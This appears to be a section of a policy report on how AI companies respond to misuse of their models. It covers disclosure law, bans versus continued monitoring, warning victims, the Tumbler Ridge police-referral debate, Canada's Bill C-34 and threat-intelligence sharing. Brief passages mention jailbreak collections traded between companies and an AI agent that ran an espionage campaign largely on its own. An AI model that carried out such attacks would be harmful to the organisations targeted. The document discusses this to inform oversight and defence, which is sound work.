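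China imposes a much broader duty. Under rules for generative AI services in force since August 2023, a provider that finds a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, for instance by warning them or suspending their service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities, even if no one's life is threatened. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, where political criticism can itself be illegal, so a provider could have to report not only a fraud ring but also a dissident who asked for help with an essay.

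### One plan under three legal routes

Suppose a ChatGPT user in Ohio uploads a six-page plan on a Thursday against an exiled journalist who lives in Chicago. The first four pages describe fake social media accounts that will discredit her. The fifth gives her address and daily routine. The sixth sets out payment for two men to break her legs on Saturday. A classifier flags the file and an investigator reads it. Assume the Stored Communications Act applies.

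On Thursday evening, OpenAI may use the Act's emergency exception, but it doesn't have to. It needs only a good-faith belief that the journalist is in danger, so it wouldn't break the law if the plan later turned out to be part of a novel. It could send the FBI the last two pages and enough account data to find the user. It should probably hold back the user's other chats, and perhaps the first four pages, unless they help to identify the attackers. The Act has no similar exception for showing the plan to the journalist herself, so the safest way to get the details to her is through the police.

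Now suppose OpenAI missed the file and an informant tells the FBI about it a month later. An agent asks OpenAI to preserve the account, then takes an affidavit to a judge, who finds probable cause and issues a warrant for the user's files and chats from that month. OpenAI must supply any chats the warrant describes and all six pages of the file, unless it has already deleted the file. Its policy is to notify users before it discloses their data unless the law prohibits this, so the agent would want a court order forbidding notice.

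In the last version, the police arrest both men and the user on Friday. The following week, a detective from another city emails OpenAI and asks for the plan and a year of the user's chats as background for a different case. OpenAI may not send either, because the danger has passed, the user hasn't consented, and the detective has no order. This is true even though OpenAI's investigator has read the plan and the detective's purpose may be good. With a subpoena, the detective could get the user's name, payment details and connection times, but he would need a warrant for any of the plan or the chats.

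| Route | The plan | The user's other chats |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure by choice | The parts related to the danger | Only those related to the danger |
| Warrant | All six pages | Those the warrant describes |
| Informal request | Nothing | Nothing |

If the Act didn't apply, only OpenAI's own policy and any other applicable privacy law would stop it from answering the detective's email. If the user and the journalist both lived in Belgium, the Digital Services Act could require what was optional on Thursday, and an American detective would have to go through the Irish authorities. The provider of a Chinese service would have to report the user even if no one was in danger, possibly to the government that wanted the journalist silenced.

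## Choosing between a ban, continued watching, a warning and a call to the police

American law leaves most of these decisions to the provider. A company that finds a fraud ring or a frightening conversation can let the model refuse and do nothing more, close the account, leave it open and keep watching, warn the people in danger, or go to the police. Some of these work well together, such as a ban and a warning, but a ban usually stops the company from watching further.

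### Refusing and banning

A refusal is the mildest response. No person has to read the conversation, and an innocent user loses only one answer. A refusal is often enough for a single bad request with no other sign of abuse, but it doesn't stop anyone who has another tool. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead with other models.

A ban also cuts off ordinary translation and editing, which a model would rarely refuse to do and which "Date Bait" largely relied on. But a banned user learns that the provider has noticed them and can come back under another name, as the person in Bangladesh did with 29 Claude accounts. The provider may not recognise them when they return. If an intruder is using a stolen API key, the provider should cancel the key and tell its owner instead of banning the account.

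A ban is a sensible default for an organised adversary. It slows the adversary down a little and costs it some money, and the provider can keep the logs it already has. An investigator who wants to postpone the ban should have to explain what the next few weeks will add to those logs.

### Watching for longer

Later uploads sometimes add a lot of evidence. If OpenAI had closed the account in the Takaichi case after the first request, it would have had the plan but not the status report, which included a hashtag that helped to confirm it. That report was the best evidence in the case, whether or not anyone was watching the account when it was uploaded.

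But an open account keeps working for the adversary too. Watching is justified only if:

harm prevented by what the provider will learn > harm the account does meanwhile with the provider's help + cost to privacy

The benefit of continued watching includes only new information, since a ban doesn't erase the old logs. The harm includes only what a ban would have stopped. A scammer who would switch to another model the same afternoon does nearly as much harm with or without a ban. Continued watching also reduces privacy, including that of the victims, whose messages investigators go on reading.

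Suppose a fraud ring steals $20,000 a day, and half of that depends on the provider's model. Investigators think two more weeks of watching would give them a 50% chance of finding the ring's bank accounts. Banks could then freeze the accounts and prevent $200,000 in later losses. The provider values the loss of privacy at $10,000, which is a guess, but leaving it out would mean valuing it at zero.

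Now suppose the provider can block the most harmful outputs while it watches. The model still edits the ring's daily reports but stops writing payment demands, which cuts the harm by 80%. The scammers may become suspicious, so the chance of finding the bank accounts falls to 40%.

| Invented numbers, over two weeks | Watch and block nothing | Watch and block harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $100,000 | $80,000 |
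| Harm done meanwhile | $140,000 | $28,000 |
| Privacy cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Balance | −$50,000 | +$42,000 |

The provider should wait only if blocking is in place and the chance of finding the accounts stays above 19%. Otherwise it should ban the ring at once. Investigators are probably too optimistic about what they will find in another week, so the provider should be most skeptical of their estimate of that chance.

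Comparing total dollar losses also ignores who loses the money. The people defrauded during those two weeks aren't the ones whom freezing the accounts would protect, and nobody asked for their consent. In 2015 the FBI made a much harsher trade-off of this kind when it took over Playpen, a website for sharing child abuse images, and ran it for almost two weeks to identify its users. The operation led to hundreds of arrests, but users kept sharing images of real children on a government-controlled server. The FBI at least had to defend its methods in court afterwards. An AI company that knowingly helps a scammer for two weeks has nobody's permission but its own, and the victims might sue.

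A provider can ban accounts while it continues to investigate. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company's investigators took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. A provider that wants to leave an account open should write down the question it hopes to answer, set an end date, and have someone outside the investigation approve any extension. If someone's life may be in danger, it should get help without waiting to learn more.

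### Warning the people in the files

During those ten days, Anthropic also notified affected organisations "as appropriate". A warning often helps victims more directly than a ban. A company can change its stolen passwords, and a man being drawn into a fake romance can stop paying. The provider can warn victims without knowing who the adversary is, because they mostly need to know what has happened.

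The warning a target needs depends on how far the attack has got. If the suspected Russian hackers who used Claude had copied an organisation's mailboxes, it has to deal with a breach, while an organisation that appears only in a plan should look for signs of an attack.

Larger internet companies have issued such warnings for years. Google began telling Gmail users about suspected government-backed attacks in 2012. It sends the warnings in batches so that attackers can't use the timing to work out how Google noticed them. In December 2021, Meta alerted about 50,000 people whom it believed surveillance companies had targeted. Both companies were writing to their own users, whereas an AI company is usually writing to strangers and may know a scam victim only by a first name and a Telegram handle.

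The stranger may not believe the warning either. An unexpected message about money lost to fraud looks like another fraud, and sometimes it is one, as in the "False Witness" scam. A provider should therefore send a warning with no links or requests, and explain in it how to confirm it through the company's public website. The channel matters even more for a dissident, because authorities monitoring the dissident's email could learn from a warning sent there that the operation has leaked.

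American law is another obstacle to warnings. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, even paraphrasing a user's messages may count as disclosing them, because the Act defines a message's contents to include its "substance, purport, or meaning". It's safest to have lawyers agree on standard wording for warnings before a case arises. The provider can also pass warnings through the police or a national cybersecurity agency when an exception allows it, but this takes longer.

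### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known decision not to call the police concerned a lone user rather than an organised group. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, Canada. The conversations were about gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

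Police say Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared it with the police. The company's system for catching people who returned after a ban for violent content had missed her. The ban may have made her harder to spot, because nobody connected the new account with the file on the old one.

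Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to them promising a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags violence. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June.

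Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company had not answered questions about exactly when it made the change. If the change came "several months" before the letter, it came before the shooting, so OpenAI may already have had both the looser criteria and an old case that met them. A provider that lowers its threshold should check its recent bans against the new one, starting with the accounts that reviewers found hardest to decide on.

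### The old test and the new one

The letter doesn't set out either test in full, but it gives enough of the wording for a comparison.

| Part of the test | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How believable | "credible" | "credible", though the letter also mentions "potential risk" |
| How soon | "imminent" | "imminent" |
| What reviewers look for | "planning" | "risk" |
| Details of the attack | Apparently a target, means and timing | The user may not have discussed them |

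The change from "planning" to "risk" is the most important. A reviewer can find planning in a text, but must predict a person's behaviour to judge risk. Someone who writes every night about hating a former school, but never mentions a date or a weapon, has shown no planning in the text. Under the new wording, reviewers could still refer that person. They would need different expertise to do this well, and OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

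It is odd that OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its test, because the killings came more than seven months after the ban. Either the June conversations suggested that something would happen sooner, or OpenAI now reads the word loosely. The American emergency exception, if it applies, limits how loosely OpenAI can read it, because the exception requires a danger that needs immediate action.

After a massacre, it is easy to say that a new test for police referrals would have caught the killer, so outsiders need to know how many other people it flags. OpenAI promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but it left referrals out of its figures for the first half of 2026.

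### The lawsuits

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

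The province's most serious allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police in 2025 and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, so it is still untested. If it is true, the wording of the threshold was only part of the problem, because people who had seen the case thought it serious enough to report.

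The province's attorney general said OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In early December, a federal judge ordered the conversations released to the public with only narrow redactions (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

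On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police and that it differs from a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court established therapists' duty in such cases in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her.

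The comparison with *Tarasoff* helps OpenAI's case, since a chatbot company doesn't treat patients and Van Rootselaar may never have named a victim. But the facts of *Tarasoff* also show that a call to the police can fail where a warning might have worked.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that the model often behaved properly within a single exchange. They reflect less well on the company's monitoring, because software could easily count 1,800 refusals to one person. OpenAI's description of the case also includes her complaint about updates released in the autumn of 2025, so she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. If many of the refusals came in that period, the second account should have stood out even to someone who knew nothing about the first.

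### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill covers chatbots with many users in Canada, though most of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available immediately. This goes somewhat further than the recommendations ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar, but someone who ignored 500 suggestions might also ignore a referral to a crisis service.

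The bill's provisions on calling the police are much weaker. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's test, this wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

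Companies would also have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times they did so. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. The bill as introduced doesn't contain the national minimum threshold that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had asked for, although the government could add binding measures later by regulation. The reporting duty could still produce the missing figures on referrals, since the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says companies must publish their safety plans.

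Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which opposes the bill, argues that the bill would require large-scale monitoring of private conversations. The bill says it doesn't oblige companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt people who express an intention to kill unless software checks what everyone writes, so Hannaford is right that the bill would require automated monitoring, though it doesn't require staff to read the conversations.

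On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so some version of the bill will probably pass. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who told the House that the government estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. The guidelines on notifying the police are therefore unlikely before 2028.

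### The government's analysis of rights

Canada's justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled on 19 October, lists freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable search or seizure, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. According to the statement, a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

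Geist (2026) writes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats one for an earlier bill, C-63, and that the new analysis concerns the age limit. The earlier statement is a poor starting point for chatbots because C-63 dealt with content that spreads to large audiences, whereas usually only the user and the provider can see a prompt, as Geist (2026) pointed out in March.

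Referrals to the police are hardest to reconcile with the right against unreasonable searches. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police need a warrant to get an internet customer's identity even if the company would hand it over voluntarily. A company that sends chats to the RCMP because an official guideline recommends it may appear to be acting for the police even more than the company in *Spencer* did. Courts would probably accept such referrals in a real emergency. A guideline that covers dangers months away would be harder to defend, which is a good reason for the Commission to restore the word "imminent" to the guideline.

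### Whether companies should report more people

The main argument against a lower threshold is that it produces more false alarms. Suppose a provider using a strict test refers 200 people a year to the police, 20 of whom would otherwise have attacked someone. With a looser test, it refers 5,000 people, including 40 would-be attackers. The extra 4,800 referrals include 20 more attackers, or 239 false alarms for each one. These numbers are invented, but the extra referrals will nearly always be less accurate than the original ones, because the clearest cases already met the stricter test.

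A false alarm could send the police to the home of somebody who is frightened, unwell or writing a horror story. Officers who expect a killer will probably arrive armed, and a mistake could kill someone. According to McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its decision in 2025, that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if, for instance, officers turned up unannounced.

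The centre adds that reporting is a last resort that works only once harm is close, and that safer design might prevent more harm. Hannaford expects people to avoid sensitive subjects if they know the authorities may see their chats. This prediction is plausible, though it doesn't rest on measurement. If a teenager stops telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, the chatbot can't advise them to get help, and the provider won't see the warning signs.

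Supporters of more reporting have good replies. A referral doesn't have to mean armed officers at the door. The provider can ask for a welfare check or a mental health crisis team, and it can say how unsure it is. The police may also know things the provider can't, such as whether there are guns in the house, so a report that looks weak at OpenAI may look urgent to them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI had already read the conversations, so referring them to the police would have taken away less privacy than the search that found them.

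Eby argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for getting them wrong. In Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*, Helen Hayes of the McGill centre says the law should tell staff what to do when they see credible signs of imminent harm, instead of leaving it to "a discretionary corporate judgment call". But a legal duty encourages companies to report too much if they can be fined for staying silent and not for raising a false alarm. Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that the bill allows penalties of up to 3% of global revenue.

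OpenAI was right to stop expecting a target, means and timing before a referral, because people planning violence may not reveal all three. The better safeguard is to have a trained person read enough of the user's history to judge whether the user is serious and escalating. Companies should also ask the police what came of each referral and publish the totals. Without those results, nobody can tell whether the looser test produces closer to 239 false alarms per attacker or five.

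### A person in crisis and an organised adversary

Much of this argument doesn't apply to a fraud ring or a propaganda unit, so a provider shouldn't use one threshold for both.

With a lone person in crisis, the evidence is mostly in the conversation. Reviewers look for stated intent, access to weapons, a grievance against particular people, and signs that the person is getting worse. They have hours or days, and usually can't confirm anything from public sources. The report should go to whoever can reach the person quickly, usually a crisis service or the local police. A ban does little for public safety here and may do harm, because the provider can no longer see what the person writes, and the person stops getting replies that at least encouraged them to get help. If reviewers ban such a user for planning violence but don't call anyone, they should have to record why.

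An organised adversary leaves documents, several accounts and traces elsewhere on the internet, and the provider usually has time to check them. A spreadsheet of victims that matches real complaints is much stronger evidence than one angry message. Local police can seldom do much about a scam compound in Cambodia or an office in Russia, so it is more useful for the provider to tell national investigators, banks, other platforms and the targets themselves, as far as the law allows. Nobody's mental health depends on the account staying open, and the provider can usually ban it as soon as further watching stops being worthwhile.

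Some cases belong to both groups, such as the one in which a user in Bangui wanted Claude to name real people as militants. The provider would need the kind of evidence an investigator gathers to understand who was asking, but it would have to act faster than an investigator, because the people named might already be in danger. It also couldn't simply call the local police, because the user wanted to send the security forces after those people. In a case like that, the provider should first call someone who can reach the people named, such as a human rights organisation that works in the country.

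## Sharing and publishing what was learned

A provider that has closed an adversary's account often has information that others could use. Given a list of fake accounts, X can search its records for them, and a hospital can block a fake login page. The provider can share indicators, a description of the adversary's methods, or the uploaded documents. The documents contain the most detail, but also the most private information about victims and bystanders, so the provider should usually share only the indicators or the description.

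### Who needs what

| Recipient | Indicators | Methods | Documents | Remove first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own safety teams | Yes | Yes | Excerpts, to improve classifiers | Names and contact details of victims and bystanders |
| Rival AI companies | Yes, as leads | Yes | No | Victims' data, and anything about the user that doesn't help to recognise them |
| Social networks | Account names, hashtags, links | Yes | Rarely | Private details of the people behind the accounts |
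| Governments | Yes | Yes | With a legal order or in an emergency | Targets' names, unless that government can and will protect them |
| Researchers | Public traces | Yes, as coded data | Redacted excerpts at most | Account data, victims' names |
| The public | Those that help people protect themselves | In outline | Short quotations | Anything that identifies a victim |

Staff who build classifiers need the adversary's real wording, because a paraphrased scam letter is a poor example of one. But the original is just as useful to them with the victim's name replaced.

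A rival company mainly needs enough information to recognise the same user. It should treat a tip as a reason to review an account, not to ban it. Otherwise one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model.

Social networks can check things an AI company can't, such as whether 20 accounts log in from the same phone. They should run these checks before removing anyone, since a real person may post the same links and slogans as a fake account. Researchers need the public posts and hashtags so they can repeat the company's search and perhaps find something it missed.

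Governments can do more with a finding than any other recipient, and they can also do the most harm. A list of exiled activists might help one government save the lives of the people on it, but sharing it with another might put them in danger.

### One finding in four versions

Suppose a provider discovers that someone is using its model to steal passwords from staff at Northlake, an invented American hospital group. The internal record might read:

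> Account 4471 has a name and payment card on file. A classifier flagged it on 3 March, and an analyst who suspected phishing opened it on 4 March. The uploads were a status report to a boss called "Uncle", claiming 12 stolen passwords; a list of 60 Northlake employees with their email addresses; and 41 draft emails, including one to a nurse, Dana Reyes, about her cancer treatment. The model wrote 38 drafts and refused three. Nine of the stolen passwords appear in the chats, but we found no trace of the other three. We also opened three unrelated accounts and deleted our copies. We believe, with moderate confidence, that a criminal group was probably behind the account.

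Other AI companies, email services and hospitals would get a list of indicators:

> The emails target nurses and payroll staff at an American hospital group, and some mention the recipient's health. The traces we found are the domain of the fake payroll page, two spare domains, the sender's address, the subject line "Action needed: your March pay", and the digital fingerprint of the attached file. We have high confidence that these traces belong to one campaign.

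The shared version of the internal record leaves out the account holder's details, the status report, the 60 employees, Reyes's name and illness, the passwords, and Northlake's name. Other hospitals can protect themselves without knowing which one the thieves attacked.

A briefing for the government would be about what is happening and what officials can do:

> Thieves have at least nine working passwords for Northlake's systems. We warned Northlake on 4 March and closed the account. We think, with moderate confidence, that the group is criminal, and we have no evidence that it is linked to a state. We have attached indicators. We also hold account data, a target list and an internal report, which we can supply in response to a legal order.

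This version cuts the same personal details from the internal record, along with the passwords themselves and the text of the uploads. It restores Northlake's name because officials may need to help Northlake.

The public version could appear once Northlake had changed its passwords:

> In March we banned an account whose user wrote phishing emails to staff at an American hospital group. An automated check had flagged the account. Our model wrote 38 drafts and refused to write three more. The user claimed to have stolen 12 passwords, and we saw evidence of nine. The group behind the account was probably criminal, but we don't know who ran it. We reviewed four accounts during the investigation, three of which were unrelated. Anyone who gets an email asking them to confirm their pay details should call their payroll office.

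Northlake's name and the list of evidence the provider holds are cut from the government briefing. The provider could add the fake domains, which would help hospitals that aren't on anyone's mailing list.

### The 2015 Act

In a phishing case, an American provider can rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides conflicting privacy laws, which should include the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing content. Competitors who exchange indicators this way don't violate antitrust law, and the section *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over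 sharing that complies with the Act.

Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows, at the time of sharing, to be personal information about a specific individual or to identify one. It can do this by reviewing each indicator or by using software designed for the purpose.

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) applies this rule to a phishing email. A company can normally share the sender's address, subject line, harmful link and attachment, but usually has to remove the recipients' names. It should also leave out a target's medical condition, though it may say that the emails contained medical information. If thieves hijack one employee's mailbox at a large company, outsiders need the exact address,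 even if it includes the employee's name, because they can't block all of that company's mail.

The word "knows" makes the rule fairly weak, since a company doesn't have to find out whether a nickname belongs to a real person. A careful provider would remove doubtful cases too. But the Act doesn't protect wholesale copying. According to the guidance, it may not cover sharing the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, and it probably doesn't cover sharing a banned user's whole chat history either.

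The Act also covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them, and it excludes anything that merely violates a consumer service's terms. Accounts on X posing as Americans to complain about electricity prices don't seem to qualify. "Date Bait" probably doesn't either, because its operators persuaded men to pay and didn't break into any computers. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, a provider needs another legal basis for sharing what users wrote in such cases.

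It is less clear whether the existing definitions cover distillation attacks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he would like Congress to add distillation explicitly, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, and has since extended it twice more, most recently until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers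 to extend the Act's protections through 2035.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to ban the government from pressuring social networks to restrict speech. His concern applies to influence operations, because officials who receive a list of suspected foreign accounts might press a network to remove them, and some of those accounts may belong to Americans. A provider can reduce that risk by sending the list directly to the network.

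Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. AI companies that are only now setting up threat intelligence teams are among those new organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies may share less if the Act lapses again.

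### Direct exchange and the Frontier Model Forum

Investigators at different companies can also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator. This is quick, but it works best when the investigators already know each other, and no outsider can see what they exchange.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a more formal channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so xAI and the Chinese developers are missing. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

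- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve detection or to build profiles of threat actors.

Most cases in published threat reports would fit this agreement badly. A propaganda team that asks ChatGPT to tidy up its work reports isn't manipulating the model, and a romance scam doesn't require a dangerous capability. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that members would get information they could act on. That's reasonable, but it leaves fraud and influence operations to informal contacts.

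Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update contains no figures, so we can't tell whether members have ever used the agreement to catch an adversary working across several models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies next.

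### What Anthropic gave Verizon

Anthropic shared methods, but no indicators or documents, for the 2026 edition of the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telephone company Verizon. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic gave Verizon 11 of the 12 months of data in Anthropic's own study of 832 banned accounts. Verizon's section covered 793 threat actors, according to the blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*.

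Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods, and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. It also anonymised the data so that readers couldn't identify the account holders.

Defenders can use the results without seeing the prompts. Over the full year, 84% of the accounts used AI to avoid detection, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Accounts in the smaller group averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. An AI company could therefore give priority to requests for help moving through a network when looking for misuse.

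Still, Anthropic could pass on only what the catalogue had entries for, and ATT&CK has none for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 involved 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, but Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score because the agent had worked so independently. Anyone who saw only the list of techniques would have underestimated the campaign. Anthropic is now discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

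Summary figures are also easy to misreport. The median actor in Verizon's data sought help with about 15 techniques. TechTarget wrote that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques", which sounds like the total for all actors, but Guru and colleagues counted 482 over the full year.

### What public reports are good for

A public report reaches people whom private channels don't. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published several hackers' aliases and a domain that imitated the French national police, while describing many victims only by type, such as "an airline". A small company that finds the domain in its records can act on it without belonging to an industry group. Someone caught in a romance scam may recognise the "mentor" and the paid "missions" from a newspaper story about "Date Bait".

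Reports also let outsiders check on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index of AI companies' safety practices, lists OpenAI's misuse reports as evidence. Without published cases, outsiders would know little about how investigators use their access to users' chats.

However, a report shows adversaries what the company can see, which may make them more careful. Because the company chooses the cases, it can leave out an investigation that went badly or an operation it should have caught a year earlier. It may also favour cases that help its business.

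### A report by an interested party

Both campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 involved its own interests. "Data Center Bandwagon" told Americans that data centres were raising their electricity bills, and OpenAI needs data centres. "Tech and Tariffs" was connected to the false claims about compromised ChatGPT data.

In its announcement of 10 June, OpenAI said the case was significant because Chinese operators were testing arguments against American AI infrastructure, not because the operation appeared to have shifted public opinion. It said it was publishing the case to help industry, governments and the public recognise such attempts. In the report, it compared the false claims about ChatGPT with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, including Lynas in 2022.

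According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT*, OpenAI is "not a neutral party" because it has sought funding for data centres. But the article notes that OpenAI didn't blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's report, called views on both sides "reasonable" and "sincerely held". He said the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded.

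Critics objected less to the report's wording than to how people used it. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, calls the operations "ineffective bot farms" and complains that headlines inflated thin evidence. Masley cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025, American voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed. The operations' posts, which hardly anyone shared, can't plausibly explain a change that large.

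Another objection is that much of the propaganda was accurate. The operators based comic strips on reporting from a legitimate regional newspaper and linked to real news stories. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that they used facts that "happen to be true".

*All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) criticises a similar analysis by the company Alethea for grouping accurate journalism with fabrications. Richards argues that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once people connect it with foreign influence. The investor Kevin O'Leary, for example, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that people organising protests against his planned data centre in Utah were proxies for China, but later said he had "no evidence". O'Leary made that claim without needing OpenAI's report, but other investors could quote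 the report to support similar claims.

OpenAI had good grounds to act against the operators because they were posing as Americans, which is deceptive even if everything they posted was true. But the company could have sent the list of accounts to X without publishing anything. A full public report on posts with little or no engagement needs more justification, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have published a report on an equally unsuccessful campaign in favour of data centres.

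Publishing was still defensible, because nobody else could have shown that the posts came from a Chinese contractor's office. But OpenAI never mentions its interest in data centres in the report, and should have stated it at the start. It could also have let independent researchers examine the evidence before publishing. A company could set a rule in advance, such as publishing every operation above a certain size, so that its interests have less influence on what it publishes.

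### What a report should contain

The table lists what outsiders need in order to judge a report, and what they got in June.

| What readers need | OpenAI's June 2026 report |
|---|---|
| How the company found the case | Not stated |
| Confidence in each conclusion | "Likely" for the origin in China, without percentages |
| What the company could not verify | The "Tech and Tariffs" operators' institution; a link to an earlier operation |
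| How many accounts staff read | Not stated, and neither is the number banned |
| Errors and corrections | None mentioned |
| The company's own stake | The campaign against OpenAI, but not its need for data centres |

The report handled uncertainty well but covered almost everything about OpenAI's own work poorly. A company can say how it found a case without teaching adversaries much, since a phrase like "an automated flag" or "a tip from another company" is enough. Anthropic gave this kind of information for the nine influence operations in its September report.

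The number of accounts read is the best measure of how much an investigation intruded on people's privacy. If readers know that staff opened 340 accounts to find 22 hostile ones, they can decide whether that was worthwhile. They can't judge this from the number of bans alone, because it leaves out the innocent people whose chats staff read.

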